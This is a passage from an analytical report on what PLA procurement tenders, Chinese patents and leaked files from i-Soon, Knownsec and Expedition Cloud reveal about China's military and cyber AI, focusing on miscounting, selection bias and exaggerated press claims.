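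That could easily happen, because the title words that count towards AI include "data", "software" and "server", and the definition given to the model is nearly as broad. Cyber purchases that do involve AI could also be wrongly excluded. One of the title words that count against AI is 安全系统, which CSET translates as "safety system", but the same four characters end the Chinese for "network security system". If a notice with that title reached this stage and the model also judged that it wasn't about AI, no person would check it. The researchers confirmed by hand that the model had extracted details such as prices correctly from a subset of notices, but they give no error rate for the sorting.

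### Why there is no count of cyber AI tenders

The most useful number for judging cyber AI would be how many of the 9,000 requests were for hacking or network defence, but Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task or technique. They explain that some notices give too little detail to classify and others involve several tasks or techniques, so a tally would be difficult and possibly misleading. Instead, they report where they noticed a concentration of requests.

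This decision is frustrating but probably right. A cyber range built around a language model could count as training, cyber offence or generative AI. A researcher who counted it in all three categories would get a total larger than the number of notices, and choosing only one would be arbitrary. Their study also largely left out requests for education and training, which they plan to cover later, so any tally they made might have missed a cyber range altogether.

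Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted their 343 contracts into seven categories and "other", but admitted that the scheme was imprecise. They put 121 under autonomous vehicles and only 29 under information and electronic warfare, a category that included network attack and defence, jamming, and software for tracking public opinion. Even if all 29 were for cyber AI, they would make up less than 0.2 per cent of public equipment awards.

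Buyers had marked about a quarter of all the records confidential or secret, so the records don't show that the PLA cared little about cyber AI in 2020. The share was about one in eight for awards but just over half for notices that set out technical requirements. Hacking tools are especially likely to be secret, so a count of public awards probably understates them more than it understates drones or warehouse software.

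### Who wins the contracts

People also use these counts to argue about who supplies the PLA. In the article that QOSHE reposted, Sun writes that private firms "are doing most of the delivering", citing CSET's finding that nearly three-quarters of "the 338 entities that won AI-related PLA contracts" reported no state ownership. But the 338 are only the organisations that won at least two contracts, and CSET didn't classify the other 1,222 winners.

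More importantly, the three-quarters is a share of organisations, so a firm with two small contracts counts as much as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned giant that won 90. Of the fifteen organisations with the most awards, eleven were state-owned companies or defence research bodies. Only one private vendor, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20 contracts.

The result depends on what is counted. McFaul and colleagues give most of the figures needed to compare the repeat winners directly. Dividing the total value of the contracts that went to state-owned companies by their average value gives the number of those contracts, about 410.

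| Repeat winners | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 (72%) | 764 (about 48%) | $100.8 million (26%) |
| State-owned companies and research institutions | 95 (28%) | about 830 (about 52%) | $286.3 million (74%) |

Even the 72 per cent depends on how subsidiaries are counted. CSET credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named one, which reduced 439 repeat winners to 338. This is sensible for measuring how much business CETC does, but it also turns a large family of state institutes into a single entry, which raises private firms' share of the list. If all the organisations removed in this step were state bodies, the private share before it would have been about 55 per cent.

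CSET didn't classify the one-time winners, so private firms could have won anywhere from about 27 per cent of all the AI contracts, if none of those winners were private, to about 70 per cent, if all of them were. By value, private firms won less than half of the $535.5 million in notices that gave a price, even if every one-time winner was private. About a quarter of the notices gave no price, so this isn't quite conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that private firms do most of the work. Defense One (2025) reported the same study more accurately, writing that China's buying of AI still centred on large state-owned companies and research institutions while its use of smaller vendors was growing.

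A weaker version of Sun's point still holds. Hundreds of firms with no declared state owner sell AI-related goods to the PLA, which matters for sanctions. But these firms may not all be fully private. CSET relied mostly on what companies reported about themselves, and it thinks many of them almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

### How dozens became hundreds

In October 2025 Cheung and Lau reported that "dozens" of procurement documents over the previous six months had explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Five months later Sun wrote that their study had looked at "hundreds of DeepSeek-specific procurement tenders".

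The larger number probably comes from the Reuters story in the Taipei Times, which reported that Cheung had analysed several hundred PLA tenders over six months. Cheung seems to have reviewed hundreds of tenders and found dozens that named DeepSeek, and the number reviewed was later mistaken for the number found.

Reuters saw a dozen tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. This doesn't contradict Cheung and Lau, since Reuters may have found fewer of the tenders, but it means a second party has confirmed only about twelve. It is also unclear how many purchases the dozens of documents represent, because one purchase can generate several.

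Datenna's web summary is easy to misread in a similar way. It lists Xi'an Jiaotong University under "Intelligent Combat" as the winner of 82 of 114 bids. The full report describes the 82 as the university's wins in military procurement since 2020, and does not indicate that all of them were for combat systems or for AI.

### What a rising count means

Counts are more useful for comparisons in which one team applies the same method to the same source. McFaul and colleagues found 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They give the increase as 16 per cent, but it is 20 per cent (they may have divided by the later figure). They conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI procurement. It may have, but without the total number of award notices in each period, readers can't tell whether the PLA bought more AI or just published more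 notices.

Tenders for specific products are easier to count than tenders for AI in general, because a model number refers to only one product and false matches are rare. The Wire China reports a WireScreen study that found PLA units and academies had sought specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. In separate work, McFaul and Bresnick refer to hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. The two counts cover different years and use different definitions, but they roughly agree on scale, which is strong evidence that the PLA is interested in American chips.

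Names of AI models are just as easy to search for, but how often they appear depends partly on how popular each model is. Notices that mention DeepSeek multiplied during 2025, after its models became famous that January. Some of the PLA units that issued them had presumably asked for a language model before, either without naming one or by naming a different one. The number of DeepSeek notices would then rise faster than the PLA's use of language models.

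The bias could later reverse. Most security software now includes some machine learning, and a unit that buys it has no particular reason to write "AI" in the notice. If language models become an equally ordinary part of these products, fewer notices could mention them even as more units use them.

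## What does a Chinese patent show about working technology?

A Chinese patent shows that somebody had worked out a design, or at least written one down, by a certain date, but not that anyone built it. Patents are as easy to count as tenders, but for about twenty years Chinese governments paid people to file them, a problem that tenders don't have.

### What the examiner checks

China grants three kinds of patent. Utility models protect the shape or structure of a product and design patents protect its appearance, so neither can cover an algorithm. Cyber AI falls under the third kind, the invention patent, which can protect a method as well as a product. Totals that combine the three kinds therefore include many filings that cannot cover an algorithm. According to China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends*, the patent office received 2.65 million applications for utility models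 in 2025, compared with 1.93 million for inventions.

To get an invention patent, an applicant files a description and a set of claims, which define what others may not do without permission. The patent office publishes the application after 18 months, or sooner if the applicant asks. The applicant must request an examination within three years of filing, or the application lapses. Examination took an average of 15.5 months in 2024, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025). The owner of a granted patent must pay a yearly fee to keep it in force.

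The examiner checks whether the invention is new, whether it is more than an obvious step from existing knowledge, and whether it has "practical applicability". China's regulation on defence patents, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) publishes in English, defines practical applicability as meaning that the invention "can be made or used and can produce effective results". The same test applies to ordinary patents. Examiners judge it from the written description, and the applicant needn't supply a prototype or name a user. The test would exclude an invention that cannot work, such as a perpetual motion machine, but a program that plans its own network attacks could pass before anyone had trained it.

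### Why people file so many

Shanghai began subsidising patents in 1999, and 29 of 30 provinces had similar programmes by 2007. Dang and Motohashi's *Patent statistics* sorts the payments into three kinds. Some provinces covered the filing fee, some the examination fee, and some paid a reward once the office granted the patent, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 in Tibet. Applicants could keep a filing subsidy even if the examiner rejected the application.

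Applicants had other reasons to file. A company with its own intellectual property can qualify as a high-tech enterprise, which cuts its corporate income tax rate from 25 per cent to 15. Universities and institutes have counted patents when deciding promotions, and funders have counted them when judging whether a research project delivered results. Researchers at PLA universities also want promotions and have to show results from their grants, although the universities themselves have little use for a tax break.

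Dang and Motohashi estimated that by 2008 the subsidies had raised a typical company's patent applications by 23 per cent and its granted patents by 26 per cent. To get these figures, they matched patent records by company name with the government's annual survey of industrial firms, which gave them research spending and patents for 1,419 companies that had filed at least one invention patent between 1999 and 2008. They estimated how a company's patents depended on its research spending in the previous year, its size, its industry and the subsidies its province offered. They then predicted what 86 companies with complete records would have filed without subsidies.

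The second number is surprising because examiners might have been expected to reject the extra applications. To find out why they hadn't, Dang and Motohashi took a larger set of 60,244 applications and counted the nouns in each one's main claim. Each extra noun tends to add a condition, which narrows what the patent covers. They found that companies wrote narrower claims where provinces paid rewards for grants. For example, a claim to a method of detecting intruders on a mail server with a neural network trained on login times and attachment sizes is much narrower than a claim to "a method of detecting intruders with a neural network". The narrower claim is easier to get past an examiner, but it is also easier for a competitor to avoid.

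A military patent claim may be long and specific only because the applicant kept adding conditions until the examiner stopped objecting. Analysts should keep this in mind, because such a claim can read like a description of a machine that has already been built.

The same study also contains evidence against dismissing Chinese patents altogether. A rise of 23 per cent means that subsidies accounted for about 19 per cent of applications, so companies would have filed roughly four in five anyway. Companies that spent more on research also filed more. An earlier study that Dang and Motohashi cite put the rise as high as 160 per cent, which would mean that subsidies produced more than three in five applications. The true share in those years may lie anywhere between these figures, and neither study covers military institutes.

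Lin, Wu and Wu (2021), in *Could government lead the way?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared provinces from 1995 to 2010, using differences in when provinces introduced subsidies. Subsidies raised the number of patents and their technological quality, measured by citations in later patents, the number of claims and the number of inventors. Results for economic quality, measured by how often applicants withdrew and how long owners kept paying the fees, were inconclusive.

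The two results are compatible, since a patent can have more claims in total but a narrower main claim. But the quality measures that rose are fairly easy to inflate. Subsidised patents can cite each other, and applicants can list a colleague who needs a promotion as an inventor. Withdrawals and renewals come closest to showing whether owners found their patents worth having, and Lin and colleagues found no clear improvement in those.

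Renewal data also show that owners were still paying for nearly two-thirds of the Chinese invention patents granted in 2013 about four years later. Inventions are the only type of Chinese patent that can cover an algorithm. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that, of the patents granted in 2013, owners had given up 37 per cent of inventions, 61 per cent of utility models and 91 per cent of designs by 2017. In the best-known criticism of Chinese patents, people still quote these figures to show that most are worthless, but the rates for utility models and designs don't apply to patents on algorithms.

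### Has quality improved since?

In January 2021 China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), complained that some local governments "blindly pursue quantitative indicators". Its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration on More Strictly Regulating* (2021) ordered them to stop paying for applications. According to China IP Law Update, subsidies for filing and examination were to end by June 2021 and rewards for grants by 2025. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) reports that a year later CNIPA told local governments to cut the remaining subsidies by at least 25 percentage points a year. The tax advantage remains, but Xinhua's *From Volume to Value* (2026) reports that in January 2026 CNIPA's deputy head, Rui Wenbiao, listed the end of cash subsidies for applications among the reforms China had carried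 out.

The office also polices what it calls irregular applications, a category that covers faked experimental data, inventions that a computer program generated at random, and inventions that the applicant obviously lacked the resources to make. It investigated 815,000 of them in 2021 and 597,000 in 2024. The later figure is about a tenth of that year's applications, if it includes all three types of patent. The fall is not a reliable measure of honesty, because the number depends on how hard the office looks. Filing agencies have contributed to the problem. National Law Review describes three firms that paid qualified agents to lend their names and together filed, then withdrew, more than 600 irregular applications.

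Wininger's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) reports that Chinese invention patent grants fell by 7 per cent in 2025. In the first half of the year they had fallen by almost 29 per cent, according to China IP Law Update's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* (2025). Subtracting the first half from the full year shows that second-half grants rose by 18 per cent, from about 491,000 in 2024 to 577,000 in 2025. Much of the apparent toughening of examination in the first half was therefore a matter of timing. Applications for invention patents rose by 5.4 per cent over the year.

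Applications for utility models fell by 17 per cent in 2025 and grants fell by 27 per cent, probably in part because the patent office had begun to check applications for inventiveness. This is the clearest sign of reform, but utility models can't protect algorithms.

The patent office also publishes an "industrialisation rate", roughly the share of patents that owners have turned into products.

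| Owners of invention patents | Year | Industrialisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 2020 | 44.9% |
| Companies | 2024 | 53.3% |
| Companies | 2025 | 54.0% |
| Research institutions | 2025 | 17.2% |
| Universities | 2025 | 10.1% |

The company figures come from Xinhua's *China vigorously pursues transformation, industrialization of patents* (2025) and, for 2025, from GMT8 Press's *China Patent Survey Report 2025 released* (2026). China Daily reported the other two figures. The rise for companies is real progress if they answered honestly. In the 2025 survey, 87.4 per cent of company invention patents came from research and development, so about one in eight did not.

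The 17.2 per cent figure is the closest available to a published base rate for a defence research institute, but it fits badly. It could miss designs that an institute uses itself without selling a product. On the other hand, an institute may publish mainly the designs it doesn't much mind others seeing.

By official count, China held 2.29 million "high-value" invention patents at the end of 2025. The patent office counts a patent as high-value if it meets any one of several conditions, such as having stayed in force for more than ten years, having a counterpart abroad, or belonging to a "strategic emerging industry". AI is part of one such industry, so an AI patent can count as high-value on the day it is granted, even if no one has used the invention.

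### A military language model on paper

The application that Haver examines most closely came from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China (OSRAC), which belongs to the state-owned arms maker NORINCO. The study's key findings give its date as December 2024, but the body of the study and the cited patent record give October 2024. The December date probably comes from a different application, which a PLA research centre filed that month.

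OSRAC proposed to adapt ChatGLM, an open-source model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, to intelligence work. Its engineers would gather open-source, human, signals, geospatial and technical intelligence and organise each kind with its own data models. From these they would build nine datasets, including one of intelligence reports and one of tactical guidelines, and then derive two more from the nine. One of the two would be updated in real time and give the model current information when a user asked it a question. Military specialists would check and correct the other, which would be used to train the model further. The patent application also contains question templates, which would let a user tell the model, for instance, to act as a battlefield analyst and identify what a commander needs to know.

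The patent is good evidence that people at OSRAC understood how to adapt a language model by late 2024 and had thought about what an intelligence officer would ask it. The patent office granted the application in May 2025, so an examiner accepted that the method was new and could in principle be carried out. The grant doesn't establish that OSRAC trained the model or had any human intelligence reports to train it on, and getting those reports is probably the hardest part. OSRAC is also not part of the PLA, so its design doesn't show whether a PLA unit wanted the model. Haver accurately writes that the patent "proposes" all this, but under a heading that describes the model as "developed by OSRAC".

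Another OSRAC patent shows that a design can be patented before a working product is possible. In April 2024 the academy applied to patent a system built around Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for "cognitive warfare", the attempt to influence how an opponent thinks and decides. OpenAI had first shown Sora only two months earlier and didn't release it until that December. When OSRAC applied, only a small group of testers outside OpenAI could use Sora, so the academy could hardly have built and tested the system it described. The patent office granted the patent in April 2025.

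Nobody seems to have published a careful count of Chinese patents on AI for hacking or network defence. Haver's study can stand in for one, because the applications it describes could easily lead to a headline about "eight Chinese military AI patents". Five of the applications came from institutes of the Academy of Military Science (AMS) or the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), both part of the PLA.

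| Applicant | Filed | What it proposed | Grant that Haver reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRAC | April 2024 | Cognitive warfare with Sora | April 2025 |
| AMS War Research Institute | June 2024 | Turning online reports of events into datasets | None |
| AMS Systems Engineering Institute | September 2024 | Summaries of open-source intelligence | None |
| NUDT | September 2024 | Extracting events from text | January 2025 |
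| DataExa, a defence supplier | September 2024 | Adapting Alibaba's Qwen for military use | None |
| NUDT | October 2024 | Processing satellite imagery | None |
| OSRAC | October 2024 | The military language model | May 2025 |
| AMS Military Science Information Research Center | December 2024 | Chinese news briefs from English websites | None |

Three of the eight applications had been granted by the time Haver wrote. None of the eight is for breaking into a network or defending one. The closest is OSRAC's language model, whose plan for signals intelligence includes a way of analysing internet traffic by source and destination. Haver was looking for intelligence uses, so the absence of cyber patents from the list is not evidence that the PLA files none.

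DataExa is the only applicant on the list for which Haver describes a related product. In November 2023, the company published a video of a military model with a working chatbot, though as a seller it has reason to exaggerate. The chatbot ran on ChatGLM, but the patent application DataExa filed ten months later describes a system based on Qwen. The application may describe a later version or one that DataExa never sold, so anyone who used it to infer the product's details could get the underlying model wrong.

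The models named in a patent application are a poor guide to what its inventors used. The AMS Systems Engineering Institute listed Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, three models that Google DeepMind never released. NUDT put OpenAI's logo in its diagrams, but Haver couldn't tell whether the university had used OpenAI's tools. The War Research Institute's application is more persuasive because it discusses using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface to adapt its model.

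### The patents that nobody can read

China has a separate patent system for inventions it wants to keep secret. Under CNIPA's *Rules for the Implementation of the Patent Law*, an application that concerns national defence and needs secrecy goes to a defence patent authority. A 2004 regulation, translated by WIPO, sets out the procedure. Applicants must deliver their papers by hand or through a confidential channel. The authority also regularly sends someone to the ordinary patent office to look through applications. If that person finds one of potential importance to defence, the authority can move it to the secret system with the office's consent. When a secret patent is granted, the public bulletin gives only its number, filing date and grant date.

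Even this system leaves out the most sensitive work, because the regulation doesn't allow secret patents for inventions classified as top secret.

A secret patent doesn't prove that an invention is in use either. Officials consider its use after the grant, when the authority has three months to send copies to the relevant ministry or PLA department, which then has four months to give a written opinion on how to use the invention. The state pays the owner compensation once the authority issues the certificate, and an employer must pass on at least half of it to the inventor. This gives people a financial reason to file secret patents too, though outsiders can't tell how much it has inflated the number of them.

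Outsiders have seen a little of what the system contains. In March 2017 the PLA released nearly 3,000 defence patents, the first it had ever declassified, according to Acquisition Talk's *Chinese government declassifies 3,000 space patents to spur startups* (2019). In April 2018 it published basic information, such as titles and owners, on 4,038 more. Go Taikonauts (2018) reported that these came from the previous three years, so the authority must have granted at least 1,300 a year on average. Most were in fields with civilian uses, such as materials, radar and satellite navigation. Officials chose these patents because companies could use them, so they are not representative of defence patents as a whole.

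If an institute keeps its best designs secret, a published patent can be evidence that a tool doesn't work. Suppose it publishes 10 per cent of its designs for hacking tools that work and 30 per cent of those that remain ideas. A working design is then a third as likely to appear in the public register as one that remains an idea. If we borrow the 17.2 per cent for research institutions as the initial probability that a design works, publication lowers it to about 6 per cent. The 10 and 30 per cent are invented. The argument applies to the tools that foreign governments worry about most, but not to ordinary intrusion detection, which an institute has less reason to hide.

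OSRAC seems not to have minded disclosing the design of its language model. Its patent was granted about seven months after it applied, less than half the average time. The patent office normally waits 18 months before publishing an application, so OSRAC almost certainly asked for early publication.

### Why better statistics don't solve the problem

Economists have several ways to discount inflated patent counts. Most of them work reasonably well for companies that sell products, but they work badly for military software.

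The simplest correction is to count only grants, but Dang and Motohashi found that subsidies raised grants as much as applications. Counting only grants does exclude applications that an examiner found unoriginal. For military work, it also excludes recent designs still awaiting a decision, which may be the most interesting.

Renewals are better evidence when a company owns the patent than when a state institute does, because a company that pays to keep a patent presumably expects to earn something from it. The fees that Lin and colleagues list start at 900 yuan a year and rise to 8,000, so keeping an invention patent for its full 20 years costs at most 82,300 yuan. A state institute could pay that out of habit. It could also stop paying for a patent on a tool it uses every day, since an army doesn't need the right to sue competitors. Renewals also reveal little about patents from late 2024,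 which have hardly had time to lapse.

Citations show whether later inventors built on a design, but they take years to build up. The Chinese patent office's own database doesn't include them, so Lin and colleagues had to collect them from Google Patents. If an engineer improves a PLA hacking tool and files a secret patent, the original's public citation count doesn't rise, so the most heavily used military designs could look as if no one had built on them.

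Foreign filings are a good sign of a patent's value when the owner is a company such as Huawei, which pays the high cost of protection in the markets where it sells. A PLA laboratory doesn't sell its intrusion tools in Europe and would have no reason to describe them to the European patent office. Counting only patents filed abroad would exclude nearly all PLA work, whatever its quality.

Dang and Motohashi's noun count is available as soon as an application appears, but it works as an average over thousands of patents and wouldn't show whether a particular NUDT application described a working program.

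### What patents are good for

Analysts can still use patents for purposes other than judging performance. A patent lists its inventors and their employer, gives a date, and describes a method in more detail than almost any tender. Those facts are useful even if nobody built the invention, and the subsidies gave applicants little reason to falsify them.

The two OSRAC patents, for example, have the same lead inventor, Zhao Yuechen. One uses a video generator to influence an opponent's decisions, and the other uses a language model to inform a commander's decisions, which suggests that one person or team works on generative AI for both purposes. Geng Guotong is the first-named inventor on the December 2024 AMS application for news briefs, and Haver also cites Geng as the lead author of a 2024 paper on how AI is changing intelligence research. Someone deciding which PLA researchers to follow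 could start by looking for these two names in later papers and tenders. When two organisations file together, the patent also documents a partnership that they may not have announced.

A patent's filing date also shows that the design existed by then. It is more reliable than a company's account of when it began work, because the patent office records when the papers arrive and applicants have every reason to get the earliest date they can. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so the newest work is missing, but some applicants publish early, and NUDT's patent on extracting events went from filing to grant in about four months.

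PLA researchers were already designing systems around language models before military tenders began to mention DeepSeek. All eight patent applications in the table date from 2024, and the models Haver reports in them include Llama, ChatGLM and Qwen. The first references to DeepSeek that Haver found in military procurement records date from February 2025.

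## Which files leak, and what do they show about AI?

The leaked files show little about AI. Published analyses of the three best-known leaks describe only one AI product in detail, a tool for sorting stolen email, and cite no document that shows a language model breaking into a network. But almost all the files date from before most people had used a language model, and each set became public by accident or because someone chose to release it. The files are much better evidence of how Chinese contractors worked a few years ago than of what those contractors can do with AI now.

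| Leak | How outsiders got the files | Number of files | Period | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | Anonymous post on GitHub, February 2024 | About 570 | Chats from 2018 to January 2023 | The person who posted them |
| Knownsec | Offer on a criminal forum in October 2025 and a brief post on GitHub | A reported 12,000, with about 60 screenshots given away as samples | Newest from 2023 | The seller |
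| Expedition Cloud | Unsecured server with files from an infected computer, reported in February 2026 | Unknown | About 2021 | Nobody, at first |

### i-Soon and its stolen email

i-Soon had roughly 70 employees and competed for low-value hacking contracts from police and intelligence offices. Whoever put its files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, seems to have picked them to embarrass the company. They included employees' chats, screenshots from phones, product manuals and sales documents. In the chats, staff complained about their pay and their police customers.

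HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* considers whether the leaker was an angry employee or an outsider who broke in, such as a rival company, activists or a foreign hacking group. The chats and phone screenshots suggest that the leaker either had administrator access or hacked to get them. HarfangLab's analyst leans towards a foreign group, but admits that this opinion has no factual basis. In September 2023, five months before the leak, somebody created an encryption key for an email address in i-Soon's name. If that person was the leaker, it would point to careful planning, but HarfangLab couldn't establish that they were the same person.

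What is missing from the leak probably depends on who leaked it. An employee with a grudge would include the complaints about pay and might not bother with engineering notes. A foreign intelligence service would probably hold back anything it could still use, such as details of i-Soon's newest tools. Neither would have had much reason to publish a representative sample of the company's work on AI.

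The files' references to AI concern the work that follows a break-in. i-Soon sold a platform for reading stolen email. An operator loads a victim's messages into it, or supplies the victim's password so that the platform keeps fetching new ones. The platform rebuilds the inbox on screen, searches for words such as "password" and maps who writes to whom. i-Soon's documents also advertise a "deep learning" component (the kind of machine learning behind most modern AI) that classifies messages and extracts information from them, but they don't fully explain what it did. HarfangLab guesses that it recognised phone numbers and addresses, matched names to email accounts, and worked out relationships, such as who was whose manager.

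This claim comes partly from sales material, which HarfangLab warns may not be entirely truthful. But sorting text with machine learning was common by 2022, and i-Soon had a good reason to do it, since HarfangLab concluded that the company's main difficulty was processing stolen data, not stealing it. The component probably existed, though the documents don't show how well it worked.

Several other i-Soon platforms advertised "intelligent classification and extraction". HarfangLab thinks, with medium to high confidence, that i-Soon had repackaged the email platform's engine for other kinds of customers. A count of AI products in the catalogue could therefore include the same software four times.

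The word "automated" can also mislead. i-Soon's automated penetration testing platform checked whether a machine was switched on, scanned it for open connections and tried known attacks against it. HarfangLab thinks that i-Soon built the platform from free tools such as Metasploit, a standard collection of attack programs, and that its main selling point was an interface that less skilled operators could use. A scripted program can do all of this without AI, and nothing in HarfangLab's description suggests that the platform used any.

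### The influence tools

When the leak appeared, i-Soon's tools for influencing social media attracted a lot of attention. One was called the "Twitter Public Opinion Guidance and Control System". After going through the documents, HarfangLab judged that the initial reporting had exaggerated the threat.

The product was mostly for watching a fixed list of Twitter accounts. An operator could also try to take over an account by phishing (tricking its owner into giving up the login) and then read its private messages. With several hijacked accounts, an operator could make them post similar things or respond to the same post. HarfangLab found no mention of creating and running large numbers of fake accounts, as a troll farm would. Phishing real people one at a time would yield very few accounts, and the owners might well notice posts they hadn't written. Lawfare listed a "Twitter monitoring platform"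 among i-Soon's tools, which is closer to what the product could do.

HarfangLab suspects that i-Soon added the posting function because an important client insisted on it or a public tender required it. If so, the leak and the tender wouldn't be independent evidence. An analyst who had found a police tender for an opinion-guidance system might take i-Soon's brochure as confirmation that such a system existed, when the company had only copied the buyer's wording into it.

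i-Soon was also more dangerous than its weak products suggest. HarfangLab calls its hacking crude and found that it couldn't develop its own exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Yet over about ten years, the company got into government bodies and telephone networks in many countries, mainly through phishing. For a company like this, AI that reads stolen email may be more useful than AI that breaks into networks.

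### Knownsec and the seller's samples

Knownsec is a much larger company, known abroad for ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices. On October 31, 2025, somebody offered its internal files for sale on a criminal forum and posted about 60 screenshots as samples, according to S2W's *Overview of Chinese Cybersecurity Company Knownsec* (2026). In March 2026 a second person gave away part of the collection on the same forum, and two days later advertised all 12,000 files.

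S2W compared what the two had made public. The samples contained lists of target countries and internet domains, and documents about probable government clients. The files given away in March were mainly academic material, product descriptions, technical documents and student presentations. In those files, S2W couldn't find the originals of the sensitive documents shown in the screenshots.

The Knownsec leak shows how selection bias can arise within a single leak. Sellers advertise with their most alarming pages and give away the ones that nobody would pay for. A reader who saw only the samples might think that Knownsec did little except prepare attacks, while the March files alone might make it look like an ordinary security company with a training programme.

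Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* reports that the most recent documents in the leak are from 2023. Either the thief took the files then, or someone held back newer ones, which would cover the years when language models spread through the security industry.

Nobody has publicly established who took the files. Resecurity's *Knownsec Data Breach* suggests an insider, but the only statement it quotes in support begins with "If I had to guess". Resecurity acquired what it describes as the complete set. KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* is also based on more than 12,000 files, though its title calls the leak "alleged".

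Most people have had far less material to work with. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026), a long analysis of Knownsec's capabilities, draws on 65 images, or about half a per cent of the reported total. These are probably the seller's samples or a slightly larger set that includes them. Some cover the same subject, since DomainTools assigns the first eleven numbered images to a single police research project.

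DomainTools reconstructs a whole sequence of espionage from these images. ZoomEye finds exposed machines, and a database of 24,241 organisations shows who owns them. GhostX breaks into browsers, Un-Mail copies the victim's email, and Passive Radar maps the internal network from recorded traffic. DomainTools writes in its opening summary that the last three tools "purport to provide" these abilities. In later sections it mostly drops that caution and describes what the tools do as fact, although the evidence consists largely of product documents and project sheets.

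Part of the analysis also seems to come from a chatbot. An appendix that lists the files refers to "the conversation history" and to files "you uploaded". It then describes what the numbered images typically contain, which is a poor basis for a claim about any particular page.

Knownsec's project sheets are still good evidence that the company was working on the projects, because they name tasks, deadlines and responsible employees, which it had little reason to invent for its own use. DomainTools names no product built on AI. It comes closest with a passing mention of "deanonymization classifiers", programs that help to identify anonymous users. These could involve machine learning, but DomainTools doesn't describe how they work.

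### Where the "internal AI tools" came from

The press treated the leak as more significant. Three articles drew on the same Chinese security blog, Mrxn, but only one described the leaked internal tools as AI. TechRadar's *Data breach at mysterious Chinese firm reveals state-owned cyber weapons* listed "cyber weapons" and "internal AI tools" among the contents. Sharwood's *Data breach at Chinese infosec firm reveals cyber-weapons and target list* called the tools "internal tools", and Cyber Security News' *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm Data Breach Exposes State-Sponsored Hackers Cyber Weapons* called them "internal hacking tools".

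TechRadar probably added the word "AI", because its article doesn't describe any AI tools from the files, though the other two may have left the word out. Someone who read only TechRadar's article could reasonably conclude that the leak had exposed a Chinese AI hacking programme.

The "cyber weapons" are also less exotic than they sound. NetAskari, a specialist blog that had obtained leaked files, saw ordinary remote access trojans, which let an outsider control somebody's computer, and tools for extracting and analysing data. According to Risky Bulletin, NetAskari's view is that police forces around the world tend to acquire such tools.

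The same program can fairly be called both a "weapon" and "ordinary". Police in many countries buy software that takes over phones, and it can do great harm to the people they use it on. NetAskari's description, "ordinary", is more useful for judging how advanced Knownsec was, because a company that sells what many others sell has no special technical lead.

Resecurity describes a diagram in the files of Knownsec's projects with the police, which includes the design of large language models (LLMs). This is possible in documents from 2023, when many Chinese companies were starting such projects. However, "LLM" may be a mistranslation of the Chinese for "big data". Resecurity also applies the term to a national engineering laboratory and to the services of a company in which a police institute has a majority stake. "Big data" would fit at least as well in both places. The claim needs checking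 against the diagram's Chinese wording before anyone relies on it.

Others have read AI into the leak without pointing to any document. Resilience Media's *Leaked Knownsec Files Expose China’s Cyber Arsenal, Forcing Global Defence Rethink* quotes Richard Blech, the head of the security company XSOC, who sees a strategy of collecting data on a huge scale and training AI to infer behaviour from encrypted traffic. Knownsec's large data holdings fit that reading, but a simpler explanation is that a police contractor hoards stolen passwords, phone numbers and identity records to look people up, which is the use DomainTools describes.

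Knownsec has since connected at least one product to a language model. Resecurity, citing public web pages rather than leaked files, describes a version of ZoomEye that works with DeepSeek and is available only to foreign users. DeepSeek's models became famous in 2025, well after the newest leaked documents. The leak is therefore an incomplete record of Knownsec's work, missing an AI product that the public could find online.

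### Expedition Cloud

The Expedition Cloud files leaked because one of the project's developers had malware on a personal computer. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* reports that the files were found on an unsecured server, which seems to have collected them from the infected machine. The server also held personal files belonging to the developer and his wife, who shared the computer.

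Nobody seems to have picked these files to embarrass the company or attract a buyer, so they are free of the bias that affects the i-Soon and Knownsec material. But they contain only what one developer happened to keep on one computer, and the people who found them decided what to publish. NetAskari's *Critical strike* gave an early account of the design, which dates from about 2021, and left out some details, including internet addresses.

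The developer worked on a cyber range that the Chinese company CyberPeace built for a state customer whose identity is uncertain. The files include photographs of the customer's written requirements. The customer wanted room for 300 users and a library of templates for copying the critical infrastructure of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina. According to The Record, the replicas covered power, energy transmission, transport and smart homes.

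An exercise has two stages. A reconnaissance group first maps the replica network and looks for ways in. An attack group then uses the map to choose an entry point and move through the network towards its objective. The platform records the network traffic, each system's activity and the operators' decisions, so analysts can replay the exercise step by step and compare teams.

CyberPeace divided the system into an internal network, which holds the recordings, scenarios and attack tools, and an external network, which holds the simulated targets. One-way data transfer devices control what passes between the two. Despite these precautions, the plans leaked from a family computer.

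Neither NetAskari nor The Record quotes a passage about AI from the files, but NetAskari reports that the internal network performs "heuristic analysis" of the logs. In security software, the term usually means using rules of thumb to look for suspicious patterns. It can involve machine learning but doesn't have to.

The Record's headline also goes further than its evidence. The files describe a platform on which people could rehearse attacks, but design documents can't show that anyone did. The article's first sentence says only that China "appears to be using" the platform for this purpose.

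### From logged exercises to AI-run attacks

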